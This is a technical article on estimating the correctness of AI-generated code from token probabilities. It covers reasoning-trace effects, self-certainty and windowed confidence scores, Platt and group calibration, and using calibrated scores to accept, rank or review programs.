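Many current models write a long reasoning trace before the final program, and the trace often determines most of what the program will contain. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026) describes one trace in which the model used 1,496 tokens to choose a method and another 1,541 to draft code. The model may then copy much of its final answer from the trace.

This changes what a score for the final code measures. For a prompt $x$, a trace $r$ and a program $y$,

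$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, r)$$

The sum covers every trace the model could have written, but the token probabilities of the final code give only the factor $P(y \mid x, r)$ for the trace it actually wrote. $P(r \mid x)$ captures any uncertainty about which approach to take.

In the earlier task of finding the second-largest distinct value, the model without a trace gave `numbers` a probability of 0.6 and `set` a probability of 0.4, so the minimum token probability reflected some doubt. Suppose the model writes a trace first, and plans to sort the list as it is in 60% of traces and to remove duplicates first in the other 40%. If every token of the code then has a probability of 0.99 given the trace, both programs score 0.99 by any mean and by the minimum. The model is as likely to make the mistake as before, but the code's token probabilities no longer reflect that doubt.

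The clearest measurements of this effect come from short answers, not code. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* tested three Qwen3 models that reasoned about multiple-choice and content-moderation questions. The models gave the final answer token a probability above 0.99 in 94.6% to 99.9% of outputs, depending on the model and the question set.

They then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from a different question that had led to another answer. The model switched to that answer in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability very close to 1. The final token's probability therefore reflects how clearly the reasoning points to an answer, even when that reasoning is about a different question.

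The same saturation occurs with maths problems. *On Calibration of Modern Language Models*, a paper at ICML 2026, compared ways of estimating confidence from token probabilities. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) give detailed figures for what appears to be the same study in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*. The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B-Thinking, with the average token probability as the confidence estimate.

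| Problem set | Accuracy | ECE, answer tokens only | ECE, whole response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.8% | 0.042 | 0.006 |
| SVAMP | 97.2% | 0.028 | 0.017 |
| GSMHard | 81.0% | 0.190 | 0.144 |

In every row, the error for the answer tokens is exactly one minus the accuracy. We would expect this if the model gave practically every answer a probability of 1, right or wrong.

The average over the whole response had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the average over the answer tokens for all five models on all three sets. But some of the low errors may be coincidence, since even a constant score has a low ECE if it is close to the accuracy. The figures in the table are consistent with an average score of about 0.95 or 0.96 on every set, while accuracy ranged from 81% to 97%.

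Token probabilities should be less saturated for a program than for a one-token answer, because the reasoning trace may leave names, edge cases and other details undecided. But if the trace contains a complete draft, the final code is mostly a copy of it, and copied tokens tend to have probabilities near 1. Scoring the first draft might then be more informative than scoring the final code, though nobody seems to have tested this.

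### Scoring the trace itself

If the trace contains the doubt, we can score the trace. In 2025, Kang, Zhao and Song, in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, proposed a score that measures how far the model's predictions are from treating all tokens as equally likely:

$$S = -\frac{1}{TV}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\log\left(V\,p_{t,v}\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the response and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. The score is zero if all tokens are equally likely and rises as the distribution becomes more concentrated.

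Unlike entropy, self-certainty gives every vocabulary item equal weight, so it depends heavily on how improbable the unlikely tokens are. In the binary search example, the probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035 give a self-certainty of 0.58. If the third probability fell to 0.0035 and the second rose to 0.2915, self-certainty would more than double to 1.31, even though the most likely token's probability stayed the same. Calculating the score also requires probabilities for the full vocabulary, which hosted models don't normally return.

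One of their examples suggests that self-certainty can detect an early mistake. A model had to solve $x^2 - 12x + 16 = 0$. One attempt wrongly factored the left side as $(x - 4)(x - 4)$, while another used the quadratic formula correctly. Self-certainty stayed low on the steps after the error, and it averaged 14.49 for the wrong attempt and 17.02 for the correct one. The wrong attempt had slightly better perplexity.

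In a contrasting example, a wrong answer had the highest self-certainty. Four of six answers to a question about the price of 16 glasses were wrong, and one of them, which came from misreading the question as a geometric series, scored 17.13. The highest score for a correct answer was 16.94.

Choosing the answer with the highest self-certainty worked better than taking the first answer, but not as well as a simple vote. With 64 attempts per problem on the MATH benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B got 49.1% right using the first answer, 56.7% using the one with the highest self-certainty and 63.4% using the most common one. Combining self-certainty with the vote gave 64.1%. Self-certainty also generally fell as problems got harder, whether or not the answers were correct, so it partly measures difficulty.

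Self-certainty is the only one of these trace scores with results on writing code. It improved the choice among several programs by about three or four percentage points on LiveCodeBench, but the models wrote those programs without reasoning first, so the result doesn't measure confidence in reasoning. A second test is more relevant because the model reasoned about what a Python program would output. Self-certainty raised accuracy from 42.9% to 45.8%, and a majority vote raised it to 50.4%.

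### Weak stretches in a long trace

An average over thousands of tokens can hide the point where the reasoning goes wrong. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, look at shorter stretches instead. They first calculate a confidence value for each position from its $k$ most likely tokens:

$$C_t = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_{t,j}$$

This value is high when the alternatives to the most likely token are very improbable. The method averages it over a sliding window of, for example, 2,048 tokens, then scores the trace by the lowest window average or by the mean of the lowest 10% of these averages. Another version uses only the last 2,048 tokens.

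The model writes many traces for each question. The method discards those with low scores and takes a confidence-weighted vote among the rest. The table compares an ordinary majority vote over 512 traces with votes that kept only the top 10%.

| Model | Competition | Majority vote | Top 10% by weakest windows | Top 10% by final stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2025 | 82.3% | 87.5% | 87.4% |
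| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 79.5% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | HMMT 2025 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 98.1% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 90.5% | 88.9% |

The gains for DeepSeek-8B are large, but the HMMT set has only 30 problems, so even the model's best result there amounts to about four more correct answers. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses for GPT-OSS-120B to high confidence in wrong answers. When a model repeats a mistake confidently, discarding the less confident traces can remove the correct ones.

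The method can also stop a trace as soon as one window's confidence falls below a threshold, which it sets from 16 complete traces for the same problem. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, this cut generated tokens by 84.7%, and accuracy was 97.9%, compared with 97.1% for the full vote. All the tests used maths or science questions, so it isn't clear that low-confidence windows would identify bad plans for programs.

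The order of the probabilities may also help predict correctness. Ma and colleagues plotted the running average of token probability over each maths response. It was similar for correct and incorrect responses at first, then tended to rise for the correct ones and fall for the incorrect ones. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) finds that how uncertainty changes over a trace strongly predicts whether the final answer is correct in maths and logic. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* predicts correctness from the sequence of confidence values, without using the question or the text of the trace.

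These results concern the final answer, so a trace with an invalid step counts as a success if the answer is right. The same is usually true in training, where, as *Tracing Uncertainty* points out, reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, not valid reasoning.

For code, the signal looks weaker. In *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) tracked token uncertainty from the start of the reasoning to the end of the program, using six models on BigCodeBench and another set of Python problems. Uncertainty early in the output predicted whether the code would work with an AUROC of only about 0.55 to 0.60. They did not test the windows or self-certainty, which might be better predictors.

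A change in formatting alone can lead a model to choose a different algorithm. Qwen2.5-Coder switched from a priority queue to a step-by-step simulation when the description of a scheduling task contained irregular capital letters. High confidence in either program would not show that the model had good reasons for choosing that approach.

### What a high score supports

A high score for the final code shows that, given the prompt and the trace, the model assigned little probability to alternative tokens at most positions. If the score has predicted test results on similar tasks, a high score is also evidence that this program works. It is only indirect evidence that the reasoning was sound, as an example with 200 made-up programs illustrates.

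| | Correct, sound reasoning | Correct, unsound reasoning | Incorrect, sound reasoning | Incorrect, unsound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 64 | 16 | 8 | 32 |
| Low score | 16 | 4 | 12 | 48 |

Sound reasoning is more common behind programs with a high score (72 of 120, or 60%) than behind those with a low score (28 of 80, or 35%). But among the correct programs alone, the share is 80% in both rows. The score is related to the reasoning here only because it predicts correctness, so once we know that a program works, the score doesn't help us predict whether the reasoning behind it is sound. The link that Xu and colleagues found could have the same explanation.

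A stronger claim would require comparing working programs for the same task. People would rate the reasoning behind each program without seeing its confidence score, and the scores would have to be higher when the reasoning was sound. Nobody seems to have done this for code. The data published by Xue and colleagues could be a starting point for the models with open weights.

Researchers could test the link more directly by inserting a false step into a trace, such as the claim about divisors below the square root, and having the model write the program from there. If the model follows the false step with token probabilities near 1, the score measures how closely the code follows the trace, not whether the trace is sound. If the model writes correct code anyway, as in the prime number example, the written reasoning did not determine the code.

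For a single program, checking the reasoning is more useful than any of these scores. A reviewer can check each step and run the program on inputs chosen to break a suspected shortcut. One run with a different number of bolts would expose the mistake in the robe program, however confident the model was.

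## Converting a score into a probability of correctness

A geometric mean of 0.95 describes the probability of a typical token in the program. It corresponds to a sequence probability of 0.129 for a 40-token program and about 0.00004 for a 200-token program. None of these numbers is the program's chance of passing the tests, because the model could have written many other working programs, and the one it did write can have a high probability and still be wrong.

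To estimate the probability that a program with a score of 0.95 is correct, we have to look at earlier programs with similar scores. If 60% of them passed, 60% is a sensible estimate for the next one. Calibration methods extend this to a curve that maps every score to a probability.

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling uses a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and always stays between 0 and 1. For a confidence score $s$, the estimated probability of correctness is

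$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a \ln s + b)}}$$

The slope $a$ determines how strongly the estimate responds to the score, and $b$ moves the whole curve up or down. Some studies put $s$ itself in place of $\ln s$. With labels $y_i$ of 1 for programs that pass and 0 for those that fail, the fit chooses the $a$ and $b$ that minimise

$$-\sum_i \bigl[y_i \ln \hat{p}_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-\hat{p}_i)\bigr]$$

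Suppose the fit gives $a = 25$ and $b = 1.7$. A geometric mean of 0.99 then becomes a probability of 81%, 0.95 becomes 60%, and 0.90 becomes 28%. With this slope, a difference of 0.09 in the raw score becomes a difference of 53 percentage points in the probability.

When the slope is close to zero, every program gets an estimate close to the overall pass rate, as in the single-bin collapse described earlier. Even when the score is useful, the estimates average out to the pass rate of the programs used for fitting, which causes problems when someone applies the calibrator to programs with a different pass rate.

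Isotonic regression fits the best step function that never falls as the score rises, without assuming an S-shape. Suppose five programs, in order of increasing score, have the labels 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The second and third labels are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average, and the estimates become 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The method's weakness is that it can estimate a 0% or 100% chance of success from very little data, as it does here with five programs. Histogram binning is a simpler method that divides the scores into fixed bins and uses the pass rate in each bin as the estimate.

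Spiess and colleagues chose Platt scaling because the more flexible methods can overfit a few hundred examples. Lin and colleagues had 1,615 to 1,917 examples for fitting, and isotonic regression and histogram binning had calibration errors within 0.03 of Platt scaling's. Temperature scaling, which they describe as Platt scaling without $b$, had calibration errors up to 0.19 higher on bugs and vulnerabilities.

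### Fitting on held-out programs

The user fits $a$ and $b$ on one set of programs with known test results and computes the Brier skill score on another, because any curve looks better on the data used to fit it. The split should be by problem, so that two solutions to the same problem never end up in different sets.

Cross-validation makes more efficient use of data when it is scarce. Spiess and colleagues divided their programs into five parts, fitted the curve on four and applied it to the fifth. They repeated this for each part, so that every program's estimate came from a curve fitted without that program. The curve for actual use can then be fitted on all the data.

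### What scaling achieved on older models

The founding study of calibration for generated code, by Spiess and colleagues, first appeared in 2024. They tested GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2-16B, all now several generations old, on three kinds of task. In function synthesis, the models wrote whole Python functions for 164 HumanEval and 880 MBPP problems. In line completion, they filled in one line in each of 1,988 functions from real Python projects. In program repair, they fixed one-line bugs, 120 from the Defects4J collection and 3,000 from ManySStuBs4J. ManySStuBs4J has no tests, so only exact matches with the original fix counted as correct.

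The study compared the average token probability, the product of the token probabilities, and the model's own judgement of its code. The two token-based scores had calibration errors from 0.09 to 0.73 when unscaled. The table gives the calibration errors before scaling and the skill scores after it.

| Task | Model | ECE before, product | ECE before, average | Skill after, product | Skill after, average |
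|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line completion | GPT-3.5 | 0.15 | 0.46 | +0.07 | +0.08 |
| Line completion | Codex | 0.16 | 0.50 | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| HumanEval | GPT-3.5 | 0.63 | 0.23 | +0.15 | −0.02 |
| HumanEval | Codex | 0.45 | 0.35 | +0.11 | +0.14 |
| MBPP | GPT-3.5 | 0.71 | 0.14 | +0.07 | 0.00 |
| MBPP | Codex | 0.60 | 0.19 | +0.06 | +0.12 |
| Defects4J | GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 0.73 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Defects4J | Codex | 0.24 | 0.69 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
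| ManySStuBs4J | GPT-3.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| ManySStuBs4J | Codex | 0.09 | 0.62 | +0.05 | +0.05 |

The average token probability was far too high for line completion, where only 52% of the completions scoring above 0.90 passed. The product of the token probabilities was far too low for whole functions. Its calibration error on HumanEval was 0.63, close to the 64.6% of problems that GPT-3.5 solved, as we would expect if nearly every function had a product close to zero.

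Yet after scaling, the product's skill on those functions was the highest in the table. The average had no skill there after scaling, even though its error had been much smaller beforehand. The product did better because it ranked GPT-3.5's functions better, with an AUROC of 0.77 against 0.61 for the average.

The conversion failed on program repair. Only 28 of Codex's 120 Defects4J repairs and 23 of GPT-3.5's passed the tests, which left little to fit a curve to. The small samples can't be the whole explanation, because skill was also low on the 3,000 ManySStuBs4J bugs. CodeGen2 often repeated the buggy line and fixed almost nothing. Its skill was 0.07 to 0.08 on line completion, but at most 0.03 on function synthesis.

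Spiess and colleagues also tried the geometric mean and found small but consistent improvements in skill. How they labeled code as correct mattered much more. In line completion, the skill of the token scores after scaling was 0.30 to 0.43 when they counted only exact matches as correct, but 0.07 to 0.09 when they used test results.

For line completion, the best method in the study was to show GPT-3.5 five similar earlier completions, each labelled as correct or incorrect, and ask whether the new one was correct. The score was the probability of "True" in the model's answer, not a token score of the code. After scaling, it had a skill of 0.15. With five randomly chosen examples the skill was zero, so the benefit depends on having a large stock of labelled completions to search.

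### How much data, and whether a curve transfers

Spiess and colleagues tested how many labelled programs a fit requires by fitting curves to samples of different sizes and applying each curve to the remaining programs. A fit sometimes needed more than 64 examples to reach positive skill, and the results kept improving into the hundreds. A few hundred tested programs is a reasonable target for Platt scaling, since evaluating a score requires that many anyway. Isotonic regression probably needs a thousand or more.

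They also fitted curves on one task and used them on another. This worked between HumanEval and MBPP, which both contain short Python exercises and had similar pass rates of 65% and 72%. The average skill of GPT-3.5's own True/False judgement fell only from 0.14 to 0.12.

The curve fitted to the product of the token probabilities on line completion worked very badly on function synthesis. The average skill fell from 0.12 with a curve fitted to function synthesis to −1.28 with the line-completion curve, and the calibration error rose from 0.08 to 0.54. Much of this is due to length, because the product shrinks with every token, so a curve fitted to single lines gives whole functions a very low probability of being correct. The curve also reflects the wrong pass rate, because GPT-3.5 completed only 33% of the lines correctly.

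A curve fitted to the geometric mean should transfer better across lengths, though not across pass rates. The code-revision study shows that it still isn't safe to reuse a curve from another data set, even for what looks like the same task.

### Sequence-level scores, the minimum and clusters

Lin and colleagues fitted a separate Platt curve for each combination of model, task, label and score. The values for the geometric mean and the average often all fell into a single bin of width 0.1. The table shows how many of the 14 models this affected and how many of the ten bins the minimum token probability covered.

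| Task and label | Collapsed, geometric mean | Collapsed, average | Collapsed, minimum | Bins covered by minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs, exact match | 3 | 5 | 0 | 5–9 |
| Bugs, edit progress | 2 | 5 | 0 | 6–9 |
| Vulnerabilities, edit progress | 5 | 8 | 0 | 2–7 |
| Vulnerabilities, checks passed | 8 | 11 | 2 | 1–5 |
| Code review, exact match | 6 | 9 | 0 | 2–7 |
| Code review, edit progress | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4–7 |

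Where the geometric mean and the average didn't collapse, they usually covered only two or three bins.

Part of the minimum's apparently decisive advantage comes from how they fitted the curves. They used the raw score, not its logarithm, and added a standard penalty on large slopes. If the pass rate rises from 30% to 70% as the geometric mean goes from 0.94 to 0.98, the curve needs a slope of about 42. If the minimum goes from 0.1 to 0.7 over the same range of pass rates, a slope of 2.8 is enough. The penalty grows with the square of the slope, so it is 225 times as large for the geometric mean, which pushes the fit toward a flatter curve. Lin and colleagues expected this kind of conflict.

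Their code review results support this explanation. The two means ranked revisions best there, so they must contain information, yet the average collapsed for nine models under exact match. The remedy is to subtract the score's mean and divide by its standard deviation before fitting, or to weaken the penalty. Either is worth trying before giving up on a score whose curve has collapsed.

On bugs, the minimum's advantage is at least partly real, because it also ranked the revisions better. The reported Brier scores and success rates imply a skill score of roughly 0.06 to 0.32 for exact matches, and about −0.05 to 0.05 for vulnerabilities with the "checks passed" label. The calibrated minimum is less useful when the label depends more on what the code does.

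Calibration had a different problem in code review, where the calibrated means for CodeLlama-70B never went above about 0.24, although 51.8% of its revisions matched the reference. The calibrator was fitted to one collection of reviews, which a language model had cleaned, and tested on another, which people had curated by hand. The first collection probably had a much lower success rate, so the curve fitted to it gave probabilities that were too low for the second.

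Lin and colleagues' solution is to fit a separate curve for each cluster of similar revisions. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers, processes each input together with the model's revision. They compress the result to 20 numbers, add the raw confidence score and run an algorithm that finds dense groups and leaves outliers unassigned. Each cluster $k$ gets its own slope and intercept:

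$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_k s + b_k)}}$$

A new revision joins the cluster of its nearest neighbour. If it counts as an outlier, its score is either converted with the curve for the whole task or left raw. The best settings produced between 3 and 13 clusters.

For bugs, the clusters lowered the calibration error by at most 0.07. For vulnerabilities with the "checks passed" label, they eliminated every collapse of the three scores based on uncertain tokens (the minimum and two others). The largest gains were in code review. With the minimum and the edit-progress label, the error fell from 0.20 to 0.08 for Qwen2.5-72B and from 0.24 to 0.08 for DeepSeek-LLM-67B. Under exact match, the error fell from 0.21 to 0.10 for CodeLlama-70B but rose from 0.06 to 0.10 for DeepSeek-LLM-7B.

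These gains are probably overstated, because Lin and colleagues appear to have chosen the cluster settings on the test data. They later found that 20 to 40% of the test set is enough to choose good settings, which for code review means 180 to 360 labelled revisions from the new source. With that many, a user could instead refit one ordinary Platt curve, which would correct the wrong success rate directly. The study doesn't compare the two approaches, so it's unclear whether code review needs clusters or just fresh data.

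### Calibrating for known groups

Clusters are hard to interpret. *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation* (Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges, 2025) instead uses groups that a programmer would recognise, based on the complexity of the problem or the code, code length and programming language.

Ordinary calibration can be right on average and wrong for every group. Suppose 200 programs have an estimate of 70%. Of the 100 in Python, 90 pass, and of the 100 in Rust, 50 pass. The overall rate is exactly 70%, so the estimate is perfectly calibrated, but it is 20 points off for both languages. Multicalibration requires the estimates to be right within each group as well:

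$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \hat{p} = v,\ \text{group } g) = v \quad \text{for every } v \text{ and every } g$$

Groups can overlap, since a program can be long and also written in Rust. The simplest method Campos and colleagues tested, a linear regression, adds a fixed correction $\lambda_g$ for each group that a program belongs to:

$$\hat{p} = s + \sum_{g} \lambda_g \, \mathbb{1}[\text{program is in } g]$$

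This makes the average right in each group, but not necessarily at each score level. A second method, iterative grouped linear binning, repeatedly finds the group and score range with the largest error and fits a correction there. It stops when the Brier score on separate validation data no longer improves.

They tested three more recent open-weight models on LiveCodeBench (1,055 Python contest problems), MultiPL-E (HumanEval translated into 18 languages) and McEval (1,707 problems in 40 languages). Each model wrote ten solutions per problem, and they kept all solutions and translations of a problem on the same side of the split. The score was the geometric mean of the token probabilities over the entire output, including any reasoning. The table shows Brier skill scores.

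| Benchmark | Model | Raw | Platt | Linear regression | Iterative method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen3-Coder | −0.54 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-OSS-20B | −0.08 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| MultiPL-E | Qwen3-Coder | −0.35 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| MultiPL-E | GPT-OSS-20B | −2.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| MultiPL-E | R1-Distill-32B | −1.63 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| McEval | Qwen3-Coder | −0.24 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
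| McEval | GPT-OSS-20B | −0.23 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| McEval | R1-Distill-32B | −0.67 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

Both group methods beat Platt scaling in every row, with an average skill of about 0.35 compared with 0.15 for Platt scaling. Two other group methods were less reliable. One, an older version of the iterative method, tends to overfit and had a skill of −1.86 for GPT-OSS-20B on MultiPL-E.

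The highest numbers in the table are misleading because most of GPT-OSS-20B's failures were cases where it produced no runnable code. When it did produce code, 90.8% of it was correct. Checking the length of the extracted code would catch these failures without a confidence score.

A better test is Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench without the outputs that contained no code. Histogram binning, which ignores groups, had a skill of 0.28 with the whole output's score and 0.12 with the score of the code alone. Linear regression with groups raised these to 0.43 and 0.40. The choice of token score makes little difference once the groups are included, which suggests that most of the skill comes from the groups. Campos and colleagues didn't test the groups without any token probabilities, so we can't tell how much the probabilities add.

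On McEval, grouping by programming language helped most and grouping by complexity helped least, though using all three groupings together worked best. The errors within each language help explain this. Campos and colleagues report squared errors, so the table gives their square roots, which show the typical gap between estimate and pass rate for Qwen3-Coder in percentage points.

| Group | Raw | Platt | Iterative method |
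|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | 75 | 50 | 19 |
| C | 36 | 20 | 14 |
| Lua | 34 | 18 | 18 |
| Python | 25 | 23 | 16 |
| High complexity | 51 | 22 | 8 |
| Low complexity | 23 | 7 | 5 |

After Platt scaling, the estimates for Rust were still typically off by 50 points. A gap that large implies that very few of the Rust programs passed. It would be wise to check that the Rust tests run properly before building such a correction into a calibrator, because a fault in the test set-up would look the same as a weak model, and the calibrator would build the error into its estimates.

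### What calibration cannot do

Platt scaling with a positive slope keeps programs in the same order, so the AUROC and the coverage curve don't change. In the study by Spiess and colleagues, scaling lowered the calibration error of GPT-3.5's True/False judgement on HumanEval from 0.37 to 0.11, while the AUROC stayed at 0.73. Isotonic regression can create ties, but it can't reverse the order of two programs either. A negative slope in Platt scaling reverses the whole ranking. It means that lower scores went with better programs in the fitting data, which is a reason to look for degenerate output or a recording mistake before using the curve.

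Scaling therefore can't make a score with no signal predictive, as the near-zero skill in the October 2026 study showed. It also can't justify high confidence when the score is weak. If 65% of programs pass, for example, calibrated estimates from a weak score will mostly be fairly close to 65%, and there may be no program for which an estimate of 95% is justified.

Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?*, analysed more than 24 million code completions in programmers' editors. They tested whether calibrated confidence correlated more strongly than the raw geometric mean with the share of each suggestion that developers kept. A general Platt curve didn't help on average, which isn't surprising, because a curve that preserves the order of the scores can't change a rank correlation and can change an ordinary correlation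 only through its shape. Separate curves for individual users or projects brought modest gains, mainly for the most active users, who supplied enough data. The study measured what developers kept, which is a different outcome from whether the code passes tests.

Fitting a separate curve for each group can change the ranking, because the same score then leads to different estimates in different groups. Suppose a model writes 100 Python programs, of which 80 pass, and 100 Rust programs, of which 20 pass. If every program has a score of 0.95, the AUROC is 0.5. A group calibrator assigns 80% to Python and 20% to Rust, which raises the AUROC to 0.80. Within each language the AUROC is still 0.5, so the new estimates help decide which language needs more checking but don't help choose between two Python programs.

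A calibrated probability of 80% means that about 80% of programs assigned that value passed tests like the ones used to fit the calibration. Some of those programs may still be incorrect, because the tests can miss bugs.

### When to refit

A calibrator is fitted to one model, one way of computing the score and one mix of tasks. If any of them changes, the calibrator needs to be checked and often refitted.

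| What changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| The model, including an update under the same name | Compare the formulas again and refit the whole curve |
| The prompt, decoding settings or choice of tokens to count | Recompute the scores and refit the whole curve |
| The mix of tasks or languages | Check the old curve on new programs, overall and by group |
| The test suite | Rerun the saved programs, then refit with the old scores |

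A new model requires the most work because even the direction of the relationship between the score and correctness can change, as it did for mean entropy between Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Changing only the tests requires the least work because the programs and their token probabilities stay the same.

If the pass rate changes but scores are still distributed as before among correct programs and among incorrect ones, there is a shortcut. The slope can stay, and only the intercept changes:

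$$b_{\text{new}} = b_{\text{old}} + \ln\frac{r_{\text{new}}}{1-r_{\text{new}}} - \ln\frac{r_{\text{old}}}{1-r_{\text{old}}}$$

Here $r$ is the pass rate. If it rises from 50% to 80%, a program that had a 60% estimated probability of being correct now has an 86% probability. The assumption is plausible when the same model gets a different proportion of easy tasks of a similar kind, but not after a switch from single lines to whole functions.

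The user can check an old curve by running it on at least 100 new programs with test results and comparing the average estimate with the actual pass rate. With 100 programs and an average estimate of 70%, chance alone can produce a difference of about 9 points, so only a larger gap is clear evidence of a problem. With 400 programs, the margin is about 4.5 points. Even when the averages match, errors in different groups can cancel out, as in the Python and Rust example, so the user should also check the large groups separately.

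If the old curve fails, the user should fit a new one on part of the new data, then test on the rest whether it predicts correctness better than a constant equal to the new pass rate. If it doesn't, the pass rate is the better estimate for every program.

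## Using the score to accept, rank or review code

A calibrated estimate is useful only if it changes what someone does with a program. They might ship it unread, choose it over other attempts, look closely at certain lines or ask the model to try again. A score that helps with one of these decisions can be useless or harmful for another.

### Accepting code without review

Suppose reviewing a program costs 1 unit and shipping a broken one costs 10. If a program has an estimated probability $p$ of being correct, shipping it unreviewed costs $10(1-p)$ on average. This is cheaper than a review when

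$$10(1-p) < 1, \quad \text{so} \quad p > 0.9$$

If a review costs $r$ and a shipped failure costs $f$, the threshold for accepting code without review is $1 - r/f$. When a failure costs 100 times as much as a review, the threshold is 99%.

The rule assumes that a review catches every failure. If reviews catch only a share $d$ of failures, they are worth less, and the threshold falls to $1 - r/(df)$. For example, if a review costs 1, a failure costs 10, and reviews catch half of the failures, the threshold is 80% instead of 90%.

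The threshold applies to each program separately. Lowering it until the accepted programs' estimates average 90% would mean accepting some programs with estimates of 80% or less, which would be cheaper to review than to accept.

The table shows what the 90% rule costs for 100 made-up programs, 65 of which work.

| Score | Programs accepted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None, review everything | 0 | 100 |
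| Uninformative but calibrated, 65% for every program | 0 | 100 |
| Informative, 95% for 30 programs and about 52% for the rest | 30 | 85 |
| Raw average token probability, above 0.9 for every program | 100 | 350 |

With an uninformative score, the rule treats every program the same way, based only on the pass rate. It sends them all to review at a pass rate of 65% and would accept them all at 92%. Using the raw score is much more harmful because, when treated as a probability, it is above the threshold, so the rule accepts all 35 failing programs.

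Even the informative score saves only 15%, since most programs still need review. Real scores may do worse. Rathnasuriya and Yang found that accepting only the programs with the highest confidence scores could leave accuracy unchanged or lower it.

Confirming that a threshold works also takes a fair amount of data. Even if every tested program that scores above the threshold passes, we need at least 29 such programs to say with 95% confidence that the true pass rate is above 90%.

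### Choosing among several programs for one task

A model can write several programs for the same task and keep the one with the highest score. *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation* (2026) describes the aim as turning pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ programs works, into pass@1, the chance that the chosen one works.

When choosing among several candidate programs for the same task, only the score's ranking of those candidates matters. If a score mainly separates easy tasks from hard ones, using it to pick a candidate can be no better than picking at random. Calibrating the scores with a single increasing function doesn't change the candidates' order, so it doesn't affect the choice.

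Calibration matters again if the highest-scoring program might be used without review. The highest of ten scores tends to be higher than a typical single score, even when the scores are pure noise. A calibration curve fitted to single programs will therefore tend to overestimate the chance that the selected program works, so the curve should be fitted to programs selected in the same way.

The most extensive recent test concerns decompilation, which turns machine code back into readable source code. *Rethinking Neural Decompilation* (Mächtle, Sriram and colleagues, 2026) sampled 100 candidate C programs for each input at temperatures from 0 to 1, then compared ways of choosing one of the candidates that compiled. One method was to choose the program with the lowest perplexity, which is the same as the highest geometric mean token probability. The table shows the share of chosen programs that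 passed the tests. Two settings use short functions based on HumanEval, and two use functions from real projects (ExeBench). The input was either raw assembly code or the output of Ghidra, a conventional decompiler.

| Setting | Random choice | Highest geometric mean | Most similar to the others | Chosen by running | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Ghidra | 68.2% | 73.3% | 71.6% | 70.8% | 92.7% |
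| HumanEval, assembly | 47.0% | 55.0% | 51.9% | 51.8% | 80.4% |
| ExeBench, Ghidra | 69.5% | 70.4% | 72.5% | 86.3% | 86.8% |
| ExeBench, assembly | 59.4% | 65.1% | 62.3% | 75.4% | 75.7% |

Choosing by geometric mean beat choosing at random by 5 to 8 percentage points in three settings and matched it in the fourth. It achieved between 5% and 35% of the possible gain, compared with about a sixth for Codex. Running the candidates worked far better on ExeBench, but it requires known input-output pairs, which Mächtle and colleagues say are rare in real reverse engineering.

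These gains may overstate the practical benefit, because they are measured against a random candidate and many of the candidates were sampled at high temperatures. Without the score, most users would take the single greedy program, which is probably better than a random one. Decompilation also leaves less freedom than ordinary coding, because the machine code already determines what the program must do.

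Token probability did much worse in a different kind of test. Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, gave four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters one correct and three incorrect programs for each task. The program with the highest average logprob was the correct one in 21% to 37% of HumanEval tasks and only 5% to 6% of BigCodeBench tasks, compared with random baselines of 30.6% and 27.5%.

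A result that far below chance probably reflects who wrote the programs more than whether they work. The correct program was always the benchmark's reference solution, while other language models wrote the incorrect ones. Language models tend to assign high probability to code written by other language models. The result is a good reason not to compare token probabilities across programs from different authors, but weak evidence about how well a model ranks its own attempts.

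When the models did rank sampled programs, the results on BigCodeBench were still poor, and choosing at random beat the existing ranking methods in the comparison. Miglani and colleagues' within-problem AUROC of 0.703 was more encouraging. Overall, choosing by geometric mean seems reasonable when the candidates already exist and nobody can run them, but the gain is too uncertain to justify generating many candidates just for this purpose.

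### Showing programmers where to look

A tool could also highlight the improbable tokens. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this with 30 programmers in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*. Each programmer corrected three faulty Codex programs, with up to ten minutes for each. One program had no highlights, one had highlights on tokens with a probability below 0.694, and one had them on tokens that people were likely to edit.

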